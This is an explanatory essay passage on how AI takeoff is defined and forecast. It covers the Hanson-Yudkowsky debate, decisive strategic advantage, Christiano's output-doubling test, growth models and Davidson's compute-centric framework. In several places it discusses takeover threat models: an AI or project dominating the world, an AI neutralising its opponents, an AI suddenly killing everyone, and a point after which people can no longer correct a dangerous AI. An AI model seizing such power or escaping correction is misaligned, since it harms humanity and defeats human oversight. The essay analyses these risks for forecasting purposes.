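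In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of their blog exchange, Hanson imagines a company called "UberTool" that develops a set of tools that help to improve one another. It keeps the best versions to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that the plan could work, and gives Douglas Engelbart's team as the nearest real example. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

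He generalises this into a list of factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap can be wide when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, because one team may get them right while everyone else gets them wrong, but luck tends to even out when quality depends on many small choices. Leaks of information and shared standards narrow the gap because rivals can copy the leader. Firms that buy from one another also stay closer, since the winner's gains go partly to its suppliers.

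Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, most importantly "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought that recursivity and the advantage that earlier wins give in later rounds explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson answered that he saw no greater cumulative advantage for AIs than for human teams with tools.

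Engelbart's failure is consistent with either view. Hanson himself says that the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools. This is a reason to doubt that such feedback loops are strong, but it also means that Engelbart's project never tested a strong one. His engineers' minds stayed the same, whereas an AI doing AI research would be improving the mind that does the research.

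The disagreement is mainly about how "lumpy" AI progress is, meaning whether it depends on a few large innovations or many small ones. In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson argues that if AGI resembles other software, a great many people at many firms will build it, with a lot of sharing, and no team will be very far ahead. The local view requires small, secretive teams to produce innovations that are much larger and more general than usual, perhaps because they are based on mathematics and basic theory.

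Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, lists three conditions, each of them rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project for a long time. A reader replied that the first two probably go together, because an AI able to improve itself would produce fast and lumpy progress. If each condition held independently for one technology in twenty (an invented figure), all three would hold for one in 8,000, but if the first two always occurred together, all three would hold for one in 400. The third condition would still support Hanson's case, and it may be the hardest to meet, since secrecy also cuts a project off from customers and outside ideas.

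His argument is strongest against the scenario he describes in *Foom Debate, Again*, in which, over about a weekend, a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement becomes able to take over the world. A company or government that already owned a large share of the world's computers would need a much smaller leap. Another of Hanson's objections would apply even then. In a passage quoted in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, he says that a dominant system would have to be extremely good at managing its own "now-enormous internal coordination problems".

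Hanson still thought that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in months, and he saw precedents in the earlier transitions to farming and industry. Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him as saying, "The issue is the relative rate of growth of one AI system" compared with the rest of the world. A person can therefore agree with Hanson about locality and still expect everything to change too fast for most institutions to keep up with.

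### Decisive strategic advantage

A lead matters most if it is large enough to end the competition. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough to let their holder completely dominate the world. The holder might be an AI, a company or a state, and might choose not to use the advantage.

AI Impacts thinks that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. Issawiki, however, lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting that one project could gain such an advantage without suddenly having better AI than everyone else combined. This could happen because a steady lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every $T$ months and the leader is $L$ months ahead, the leader's capability is greater by a factor of $2^{L/T}$. A six-month lead therefore puts the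 leader about 19 per cent ahead when capability doubles every two years, but ahead by a factor of 64 when it doubles every month. Kokotajlo adds that a project's rate of innovation should rise with the number of innovations it can use, which would widen the gap further.

This argument works only if the lead stays at six months. If the leader's methods leak within weeks, or rivals can buy access to its systems, $L$ shrinks along with $T$ and the factor may hardly change. Issawiki suggests that Christiano doubts there would be a single winner for this kind of reason, because the runners-up would have AI almost as good as the leader's and could resist long enough to catch up. That seems right for a 19 per cent lead, but much less so for a factor of 64. It also matters whether defence is easier than attack, because a modest lead might be decisive in some conflicts and useless in others.

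Kaj Sotala has used "individual" takeoff for the case with one project and "collective" takeoff for the case with many. A commenter on a survey of takeoff definitions wanted to divide collective takeoffs into those where the systems don't compete directly and "multipolar" ones where they do. A takeoff without a single winner isn't necessarily safe. In the commenter's multipolar case, systems might respect one another's property and still put every available resource into competing, which would leave very little for people.

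### Where the main authors stand

That survey, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020), collects more than a dozen definitions and is the best guide to who means what. Issawiki's comparison covers fewer authors but sets them side by side. Its "discontinuity" column needs some care because it records whether one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined, which is a form of the third property, one project's lead. A jump that every project made together would be marked "no" in that column, even if it was a thousand years ahead of trend.

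The table below combines the two sources, with breaks in the trend and leads kept apart.

| Author | Speed | Break with the earlier trend | One project far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Very quick | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom | Three classes, by elapsed time | Not part of the definition | More likely if takeoff is fast |
| Christiano | Very quick in the end, after a gentler acceleration | No | No |
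| Kokotajlo | Quick, with an intelligence explosion | No | Yes, in some scenarios |
| Hanson | Quick | Depends on the trend | No |
| Drexler | Not specified | No | Probably not |

Hanson's entry is hard to classify as continuous or discontinuous because he regards history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the last. Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress, but points out that extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated the nineteenth. A new growth mode breaks the recent trend even though it fits the longer series of modes.

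Eric Drexler expects AI to consist of many specialised services. By the time any single system can do a whole range of tasks, he expects separate services to be able to do each of them better. He also treats self-improvement as a spectrum, ranging from the whole world working to improve a system to a system improving itself with almost no outside help. Technology as a whole already improves itself in the first way, so for Drexler the question is how far AI research will move towards the second.

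Some of Barnett's other entries concern only one of these properties. In "accelerating change", mostly associated with Ray Kurzweil, capability follows smooth exponential curves. The "event horizon" is a point beyond which current models of progress break down, nearly the opposite of a continuous takeoff. Neither implies anything about whether one project gets ahead of the others.

### Gradual progress followed by an abrupt takeoff

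Progress might also be gradual up to some threshold and abrupt after it. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes AI that improves as in a soft takeoff until its general intelligence is somewhat below human level, then crosses a threshold and improves as in a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* allows for something similar, in that an AI might become able to do AI theory through a cascade that began at a more primitive level.

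Drexler thinks any fast takeoff will probably come when the world is already far along a slow one. He finds it extremely implausible that humanity would encounter high-level AI without first having AI that a clever, well-funded group could use to decisive effect. If so, people using narrower systems could gain a decisive strategic advantage before any abrupt takeoff began.

Whether the mixed case counts as hard or soft depends on when takeoff starts. If it starts at human-level AI, all the gradual progress comes before takeoff, and the takeoff is hard. If it starts when AI first changes the world substantially, most of the takeoff is soft and only the end is hard. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes a related distinction between a discontinuous takeoff and a fast but continuous one.

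The mixed case may have only some of the benefits that people tend to attribute together to slow takeoff. According to Issawiki's review of the benefits Christiano gives, it would still be obvious well in advance that AI was going to transform the world, and policymakers would still have time to respond. Two other benefits might be lost. Developers could experiment with safety methods during the gradual phase, but the methods might fail on a general system that works differently from its narrow predecessors. Rivals might not have AI that is nearly as good as the leader's, because the first system across the threshold could be much better than anything below it.

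Yudkowsky and Christiano make different predictions about the years in which people could still prepare. In Issawiki's comparison, Yudkowsky expects no significant changes to the world before the critical threshold, while Christiano expects many. Issawiki also questions whether they really disagree, since one may be talking about speed after the threshold and the other about what comes before it, but their predictions for the period before the threshold conflict.

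### The argument over "slow"

Christiano's use of "slow takeoff" for a path that accelerates smoothly has annoyed people for years. The best-known complaint is *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), by the LessWrong writer Raemon. Raemon long thought the phrase meant a takeoff that took more calendar time, and fears that policymakers will make the same mistake or conclude that AGI is far away.

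Raemon's main argument is that a smooth takeoff may finish sooner than a sharp one. Suppose that AGI requires twenty more years of research at the pace people work without AI. In the sharp case, AI is no help until the end, so AGI arrives in year 20 and superintelligence perhaps a week later. In the smooth case, people work unaided for four years, AI doubles their pace for the next four, and after that it quadruples it. They complete 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 years of research by year 10, so the "slow" takeoff produces AGI a decade before the "fast" one. This assumes that AGI is equally difficult in both cases. Someone who expects a sharp takeoff because they think there is a simple algorithm yet to be discovered might not accept that assumption.

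Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", which have a longer history. Raemon also finds "continuous" and "discontinuous" acceptable, but doubts that people will use words with so many syllables. Others dislike "continuous" because of its mathematical meaning, and Barnett reports that some of them prefer "gradual" or "incremental".

One commenter objected that "smooth" and "sharp" miss the most important quantity, the time between the first AI that can transform the world and AI that is far beyond people. Suppose the first takes $3 \times 10^{33}$ computing operations to train and the second takes $10^{34}$. Developers could get from one to the other in about a year just by scaling up, without any jump, so the takeoff would be smooth but short. The commenter suggested "long duration" and "short duration", which Raemon trimmed to "long" and "short". But those words sound too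 much like long and short timelines, the confusion Raemon was trying to end.

"Hard" and "soft" have the same problem, because writers often use "soft" and "slow" interchangeably, as a textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes. The textbook also says that slow takeoffs typically show linear or exponential growth, although Christiano's version ends in hyperbolic growth. Another of Raemon's readers thought "fast" was a perfectly natural word for a steep curve, and proposed that forecasts describe both whether takeoff is rapid or gradual and whether it starts soon or late. That would resolve the confusion over timelines, but a forecaster would still have to say separately whether one project gets ahead.

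## Takeoff defined by the growth of economic output

People who define takeoff by output are measuring an impact takeoff. Because world output has a unit of measurement and a long historical record, which capability lacks, they can compare this takeoff with earlier accelerations in growth and bet on it.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson argues from both history and economic theory that the world economy could come to double within months. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) presents the historical argument by fitting curves to estimates of world output over two million years. The early figures are population estimates, used because income per head stayed near subsistence for most of that time. In each growth mode Hanson identifies, output doubles at a roughly constant interval until a much faster mode takes over.

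Hanson combined the modes in two ways. One adds four exponential curves, and the other blends three, with a parameter for how abruptly growth shifts from each mode to the next.

| Mode | Doubling time with four added curves | Doubling time with three blended curves |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode, from about 1730 | 58 years | – |
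| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson then supposed that the next mode would speed up growth by as much as one of the earlier changes did. On the blended curves, the next doubling time is 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which earlier change is used. On the added curves, it is about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. He prefers the blended version, but the two fit the record almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 per cent, so the data don't show whether the next mode would double output in two weeks or in four years. The estimates also rest on only three or four past changes, one of which is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations.

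In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson writes that growth might speed up 60- to 250-fold, so that an economy now doubling every 15 years would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Hanson's shorter range fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years, which comes from the blended curves, but the world economy had not grown that fast.

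The theoretical argument is that labour is the one major input the economy can't produce quickly. Hanson points out in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can usually double physical capital in weeks or months, but the capital is little use without more workers. If factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the economy might double every month or so.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, works out a more cautious version. Output in his simplest model grows at the rate

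$$g_Y = \frac{g_A + h\,g_H + m\,c}{1-k-m}.$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of general technology, $g_H$ is that of the human population, and $c$ is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights of human labour, computers and other capital in production are $h$, $m$ and $k$. Hanson sets $g_A$ at 1 per cent and $g_H$ at 1.5 per cent, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years, so $c$ is about 35 per cent. While people do the jobs that need intelligence, $h = 0.25$, $m = 0.02$ and $k = 0.5$, and output grows by 4.3 per cent a year. When machines become cheap enough to do those jobs, computers take on labour's weight, so $h = 0$ and $m = 0.27$. Growth then rises to 45 per cent a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

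The numerator grows fivefold because falling computer prices now lower the cost of much more of production. The denominator roughly halves because investors can turn extra output into extra machine workers, but not into extra people. The result is sensitive to the weights. When Hanson raises all three weights by a fifth, the doubling time falls below six months. When he reserves a weight of 0.05 for jobs that only people can do, it lengthens to 27 months.

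Hanson calls these estimates conservative, and in one respect they are, because he assumes that computer prices fall at the same pace however fast the economy grows. When he instead assumes that technology improves with production experience, growth can keep accelerating. But new machines in his model appear instantly and never wear out, which favours fast growth.

Neither argument depends on machines being smarter than people. Hanson thinks that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as people would be enough. An economic takeoff could therefore begin and end without superintelligence, whereas takeoff by the LessWrong wiki's definition ends when AI becomes superintelligent.

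### Christiano's four-year test

In 2018 Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. AI Impacts quotes a further clause, that in a slow takeoff an eight-year doubling would also come before a two-year doubling. Christiano reasoned that merely very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. The first might produce growth of 50 per cent a year and the second, years later, 100 per cent.

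The word "complete" is essential because it requires the four-year interval to end before the one-year interval begins. Without this requirement, nearly every takeoff would count as slow, since any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year interval in which it also at least doubles, unless output was shrinking beforehand.

The test also assumes that output will at some point double within a year. This never happens in Hanson's economy, which doubles every 18 months and grows by about 57 per cent over a year. The eight-year clause still applies. If growth switched straight from 4.3 to 45 per cent, output would have risen by only about 41 per cent in the eight years before the first two-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as fast.

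For an example with a gradual start, let AI account for 1 per cent of world output. The rest grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI part multiplies by a factor $g$ each year. If the two parts simply add up, output after $t$ years is

$$Y(t) = 0.01\,g^t + 0.99\,(1.03)^t.$$

The first one-year doubling begins when $Y(t+1) = 2Y(t)$. At that moment AI output equals $0.97/(g-2)$ times the output of everything else.

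| | AI output triples yearly | AI output quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| First one-year doubling begins | After 4.3 years | After 2.9 years |
| AI output then, relative to the rest | 97% | 49% |
| Growth of total output over the four years before | 2.19-fold | 1.67-fold |
| First four-year doubling ends | Two months before the one-year doubling begins | Four months after the one-year doubling begins |
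| Christiano's label | Slow | Fast |

(In the quadrupling case, the four years start before AI reaches 1 per cent of output, so the calculation extends its growth backwards to about 0.2 per cent.)

The border between slow and fast takeoff lies at a growth factor of about 3.2 a year. Takeoff is slow if AI output triples yearly, doubling every 7.6 months, and fast if it quadruples, doubling every six. AI's starting share of 1 per cent of output affects the dates but not the label. People living through the two cases would see much the same events, with AI reaching half of output in 4.3 years in the slow case and 3.4 years in the fast one. If statisticians published only annual totals, the quadrupling case would be classified as slow for most choices of the month in which the accounting year begins.

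The test is still a good forecasting question because it has a definite answer. But a label that depends on a few months conveys little about what a takeoff would be like, and a forecaster's probability of "fast" can change a lot when the history they expect has barely changed. Christiano's own probability of fast takeoff rose from 30 per cent to 40–50 per cent in a later reply under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, with almost all of the new figure on cases quite close to the border. Meanwhile, his probability of a much more sudden jump had fallen below 10 per cent.

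### AI revenue before explosive growth

Christiano later suggested a measure that would provide evidence earlier, based on how much AI earns before it is powerful enough to double economic output each year. In a slow takeoff, general AI systems would be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. In a fast takeoff they would be earning less, and Christiano gave a range from $10 million, which "ten people in a basement" might earn, to $10 trillion.

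That range covers six powers of ten. Christiano estimated the 2023 revenue of general AI systems at about $1 billion, two powers of ten above the bottom. Believers in slow takeoff were sure that revenue would reach that level. If believers in fast takeoff had spread their probability evenly over the six powers of ten, they would have given it only a two-thirds chance. Reaching $1 billion should therefore have shifted the odds towards slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion a year, the factor would be 3.

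One critic answered that a belief in fast takeoff implies nothing about how much weaker systems will earn. Translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were using poor machine translation in the 1990s, so hardly anyone should have expected AI revenue to level off below $1 billion. Christiano replied that if weaker systems transform the world first, takeoff is slow whatever comes afterwards, so believers in fast takeoff must expect a ceiling somewhere on what weaker systems earn. He is right about that, but the factor of 3/2 comes from spreading probability evenly. Someone who expects the ceiling to lie between $1 trillion and $10 trillion has no reason to change their mind when revenue reaches $100 billion.

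Revenue also depends on accounting. A company that uses its AI for its own research may record no sale, although that use could matter most for takeoff. For this reason, Christiano thought the cost of running AI might be a more reliable measure.

### Objections to output as a measure

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily and still have little effect on total output until it was about to become transformative. In the tripling case above, AI output follows a smooth trend, but total output grows by 5, 9, 19, 42, 86 and then 137 per cent in successive years. Someone watching only total output would see two fairly ordinary years before growth rose sharply.

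Christiano accepted the simple model but thought that real economies differ from it in ways that mostly slow takeoff. People and AI can produce more together than separately, so AI would raise output while it was still a small part of the economy. AI progress also depends on computers and experiments, which would not multiply as fast as AI labour. AI's growth was also coming partly from a rapid rise in investment, and that rise could slow once the sums were very large.

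He also saw reasons why takeoff might be faster. Most AI labour might go into AI research, and because few people work in that field, AI could speed it up long before matching the whole human workforce. He thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on the value given to AI research relative to other mental work. If so, the output test lacks the definite answer that is its main attraction.

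Prices cause a similar problem. Suppose AI makes half of the goods in a fixed basket almost free and doesn't change the price of the other half. The price of the basket falls by about half, so measured output roughly doubles, whether the first half became ten or ten thousand times cheaper. Updating the basket creates a related difficulty, because people may end up spending very little on the goods that improved most.

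Output can also lag well behind technology. Kokotajlo describes a case in which new products take several years to spread while AI research keeps accelerating. During those years, everyone can see AI improving, and weaker systems earn large profits and fail in ways people can learn from. But by the time robots and self-driving cars affect total output, far more powerful technology has arrived, and growth rises from 3 to 300 per cent a year without a period of growth at around 30 per cent. That takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, although people had years of warning.

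He also describes the reverse case, in which a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by the test even though it is already too late for people to intervene.

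Both cases depend on what Kokotajlo calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He gives several reasons why it might come before growth accelerates:

- The skills needed to win in politics or war may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up a whole economy.
- A single system costing a million dollars a day could be the power behind a political faction, whereas replacing workers across the economy requires AI that is cheaper than people.
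- New factories and products take years to build, and established firms resist them.
- Rival powers might keep their best AI off the market.

In a starker version of the objection, Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. He would happily predict that no four-year doubling of output will come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI transforming the solar system over a few days could count as that one-year doubling.

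Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. The comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, where he makes this case, include an attempt to rescale the period to modern speeds. United States output would double in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then again in seven. An observer would begin to suspect a new growth mode only at the end of those seven years, so output would give a signal, but a late one. The precedent is weaker as evidence about AI, because the conquerors' advantages did not come from the steam-driven industry that later accelerated growth, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on it.

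Christiano defends this definition by arguing that output is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage. That holds if the abilities that win wars arrive together with those that raise output. But nobody has shown that they will, and a single expensive system is enough for one to arrive before the other. Output growth could therefore come too late to show whether people will be able to correct a dangerous AI.

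Kokotajlo would define a slower takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. Takeoff is slower to the extent that smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, AI systems are diverse, alarm about AI is widespread, many projects share in the progress, and the world has already become strange. He admits that this definition is too vague to settle a bet, but he would rather make it more precise than keep a precise definition that measures the wrong thing.

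### Nordhaus's tests and the Takeoff Tracker

Economists have mostly approached the subject without the words "hard" and "soft". William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, asked in 2021 whether the world was approaching an "economic singularity". He meant a boundary in the growth of computing and AI beyond which economic growth rises rapidly, as ever faster improvements "cascade through the economy". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists his six tests:

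1. Capital is a gross substitute for labour, meaning roughly that producers can replace workers with machines easily enough for machines to take a growing share of income as they multiply.
2. Productivity growth is rising.
3. Capital's share of income is rising.
4. The amount of capital relative to output is rising, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
5. Information technology is a rising share of capital.
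6. A rising amount of productivity growth is missing from the standard economic accounts.

Nordhaus concluded that "the economic singularity is not near". In a 2025 revision of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek report that updating his analysis doesn't change this conclusion.

The Stanford lab's Takeoff Tracker, which Philip Trammell helps to run, keeps the tests on productivity growth, capital's share and information technology. It leaves out substitution and unmeasured productivity because timely figures are hard to get. It also leaves out the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear whether the ratio would rise or fall. The ratio would rise if machines multiplied before they raised output much, as Nordhaus's test supposes, but in an economy that runs on capital, each machine would eventually produce more and more, and the ratio would fall. The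 tracker adds several other indicators, such as interest rates and energy use, for a total of twelve, mostly of the United States economy. These were the readings in June 2026.

| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business capital |
| Mild | Information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; growth in electricity generation |
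| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity; ten-year real interest rates; capital's share along the whole supply chain, both for electronics and for the highest-scoring industry; growth in energy consumption |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff" in these figures. For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend up to 2019 and then simulate the years since as if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading above 80 per cent of the simulations counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one above 95 per cent counts as strong. An indicator can therefore score as strong evidence just by continuing an old upward trend, and the lab describes both of the strong readings as continuations of historical trends.

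Even if nothing unusual were happening, about one indicator in five, or two to three of the twelve, would show mild or strong evidence by chance. Five of the tracker's indicators do. That is slightly suggestive, but several indicators measure overlapping things, so these aren't five independent pieces of evidence. The direct measures of faster growth, in output and productivity, are all neutral.

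The neutral readings are good evidence that a large impact takeoff had not begun, but much weaker evidence about what is coming. Trammell and Korinek note that if AI first automates research, the theory predicts little warning in ordinary economic statistics. In the tripling example, total output grows by 5 per cent in the first year, little more than it would without AI, even though the first one-year doubling is about four years away.

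### When growth models produce an explosion

*The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, defines "explosive growth" as at least ten times the average growth rate of the past century, or about 20 per cent a year, for at least a decade. Tom Davidson set the threshold at 30 per cent in a 2021 report. At 20 per cent a year, output doubles in 3.8 years, so a decade of growth that Clancy and Besiroglu would call explosive is what Christiano expects in a slow takeoff.

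Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, describes the usual mechanism. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop ended around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and the growth rate has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI that could substitute for people would restore the loop, because the economy could use extra output to create more AI workers and researchers.

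Whether that leads to an explosion depends on what AI automates. Trammell and Korinek begin with production. Today machines and workers are complements, so extra machines are of limited use without better or more numerous workers. If AI made them perfect substitutes, output would be

$$Y = AK + BL,$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour, and $A$ and $B$ measure how productive each is. In this model $A$ is also the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If $A$ is constant, machines multiply at a constant rate and growth is exponential, though probably much faster than now. If $A$ itself grows at a constant rate, growth is double-exponential, meaning that the growth rate grows exponentially. A growth rate of 20 per cent that rose by a twentieth each year would reach 40 per cent after 14 years and 80 per cent after 28. Output would become enormous but would still be finite at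 every date.

Limited natural resources could prevent this acceleration. If land and other fixed resources always receive 5 per cent of income, steady technological progress makes output grow exponentially at $1/0.05 = 20$ times the rate of that progress, compared with only 1.5 times when capital receives its present share of about a third. Technology that improved by 1 per cent a year would therefore give growth of 20 per cent a year instead of 1.5 per cent. Growth would eventually stop altogether if output couldn't rise without more of some limited resource, but Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit will take effect soon.

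Growth without bound, or hyperbolic growth, requires a stronger feedback loop. The relevant case is the automation of research. Trammell and Korinek write the growth rate of technology, with a constant population and fully automated research, as

$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, each advance raises the growth rate and growth is hyperbolic. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If $\beta$ is greater, technology keeps improving but more and more slowly.

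Estimates of $\lambda/\beta$ fall on both sides of 1. One estimate for the whole economy is about 1/3, which would be consistent with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1.5$. In that case, every doubling of technology halves its growth rate. Another estimate, which allows for a decline in the average ability of researchers as their numbers have grown, is about 3/5. The ratio may be as high as 5 for semiconductors, and it seems to be above 1 for the efficiency of AI software. But the semiconductor and software figures assume that each field got no help from progress elsewhere and that research effort is its only input. If AI research also depends on data from the wider economy, automated researchers could run short of data.

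Even a ratio below 1 allows a temporary burst. Trammell and Korinek estimate that AI software as efficient as the brain would let the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity had been doubling every ten months. Research could speed up greatly and perhaps lead to ways to automate production before the burst faded.

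Their main results for the long run are as follows.

| What AI automates | Further assumption | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology fixed | Faster exponential |
| Production | Technology improves at a steady rate | Double-exponential |
| Production | As above, with resources taking a fixed share of income | Faster exponential |
| Research | $\lambda < \beta$ | Exponential only if population grows, then somewhat faster |
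| Research | $\lambda > \beta$ | Hyperbolic |
| Research | Experiments have to run in sequence | Up to a fixed maximum rate |
| Both | Research responds to extra researchers, and resources take only a small share | Hyperbolic |

When AI automates both production and research, better technology raises output, the extra output is used to build more machines, and those machines do more research. This feedback loop can make growth hyperbolic even if ideas quickly become harder to find.

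The most dramatic results all assume that machines can replace people almost completely. In *The Great Inflection*, the economist Matt Clancy thinks past automation has not accelerated growth because it replaced people only partly. If invention requires many tasks and machines do half of them instantly, the other half still take as long as before. Retraining the displaced workers to do the remaining tasks doubles the speed, but only once. In Clancy's example, machines take over 1 per cent of tasks each year while every task becomes 1 per cent harder. The two effects cancel out, so growth stays constant through decades of automation, much as it did in the twentieth century. Explosive growth requires much faster automation, or machines that can do everything.

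Tamay Besiroglu, the other participant, replies that AI could increase output ten- or a hundredfold even if it could not do a quarter of tasks, because digital workers are so easy to multiply. The two agree that the speed of automation is decisive. A tenfold increase in output over ten years is growth of 26 per cent a year, but over a century it is 2.3 per cent a year. Besiroglu expects automation to take decades at most, because AI might take over many tasks at once, whereas earlier machines each replaced a small part of production. He puts the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent if AI automates the vast majority of tasks, while Clancy puts it at 10 to 20 per cent.

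Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes complete automation and still finds no singularity. AGI in this model is the knowledge of how to do any kind of valuable work with computing power. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but it can't limit growth, so Clancy's problem disappears. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power.

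If AGI also does scientific research, the growth rate becomes

$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right),$$

where $g_Q$ is the growth rate of computing power and $\beta$ again measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With computing power growing at 30 per cent a year and $\beta = 3$, output grows at 40 per cent. That would be extraordinary by any historical standard, but the rate is constant, and output never doubles within a year, so Christiano's four-year test would not apply.

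Restrepo's model has no singularity because it assumes that computing power grows at a constant exponential rate set outside the model. Better technology makes each computer more productive but doesn't make the stock of computers grow any faster. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the economy reinvests a share of its output. If Restrepo's economy spent a fixed share of output on computers at a constant price, computing power would grow faster as technology improved, research would speed up in turn, and growth would become hyperbolic. Restrepo acknowledges that an explosion of growth would require an explosion of computing power. The two models therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about how quickly an economy run by AI could build more chips, data centres and power stations.

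## Takeoff defined by the share of work AI can do and by its effects

Economic output reflects AI only once people use it, so a measure of the work AI could do, deployed or not, can show a takeoff earlier. The best-known definition of this kind comes from Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. It defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate 100 per cent, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020.

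### "Readily" and "automate"

A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. A plumber's job includes both purely physical tasks and cognitive ones, such as looking at a leak and deciding what to do about it. The weight of a task is the share of all pay that people earned while doing it. If accountants and others earned 1 per cent of the world's pay while checking invoices, that task has a weight of 1 per cent.

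AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their workflows so that AI could do it in practice, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. For example, AI cannot readily write a hospital's discharge letters if doing so would first take three years of work on the hospital's records.

Automating a task also requires enough computing power to run the necessary copies of the AI. *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's companion note, gives the example of email. If people write a billion emails a day, AI can automate the job only when it can write more than a billion equally useful ones a day. A single machine able to perform half of all cognitive tasks could therefore automate almost none of them.

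In Davidson's simulations this second requirement usually changes the length of takeoff by less than a year, because training a very capable model takes far more computing power than running it. The blog Astral Codex Ten repeats his calculation that if developers train an AGI over four months with $10^{32}$ operations, a tenth of the same computers could then run 100 million copies. The number of copies matters more if AGI takes less computing power to train, since its developers might then have too few computers to replace everyone.

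Davidson admits that 20 per cent is a fairly arbitrary starting point. AI might reach 5 per cent through one isolated success, such as driving, and by 50 per cent it might already be transforming the world. At 20 per cent it could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output of about $100 trillion, half of which pays for labour. At 100 per cent it could replace all human cognitive work, and Davidson thinks it would then very probably be able to disempower humanity if that were its goal.

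Bostrom's takeoff begins roughly where Davidson's ends. Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after AGI, so the same future could contain a three-year takeoff by Davidson's definition, followed by an eight-month takeoff by Bostrom's.

Fixed weights cause a problem at the lower threshold. Most people in 1700 worked on farms, and machines have since taken over most of that work without coming near general intelligence. AI could likewise take over 20 per cent of the work of 2020 by methods that will never reach 100 per cent. Takeoff would then have begun by Davidson's definition, but this would not be a sign that AGI was close.

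### From a training gap to a number of years

Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is measured in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half as many operations, effective compute doubles. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the approach to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used the human brain to estimate how much computing power training AGI would take. Davidson added the effect of AI on AI research.

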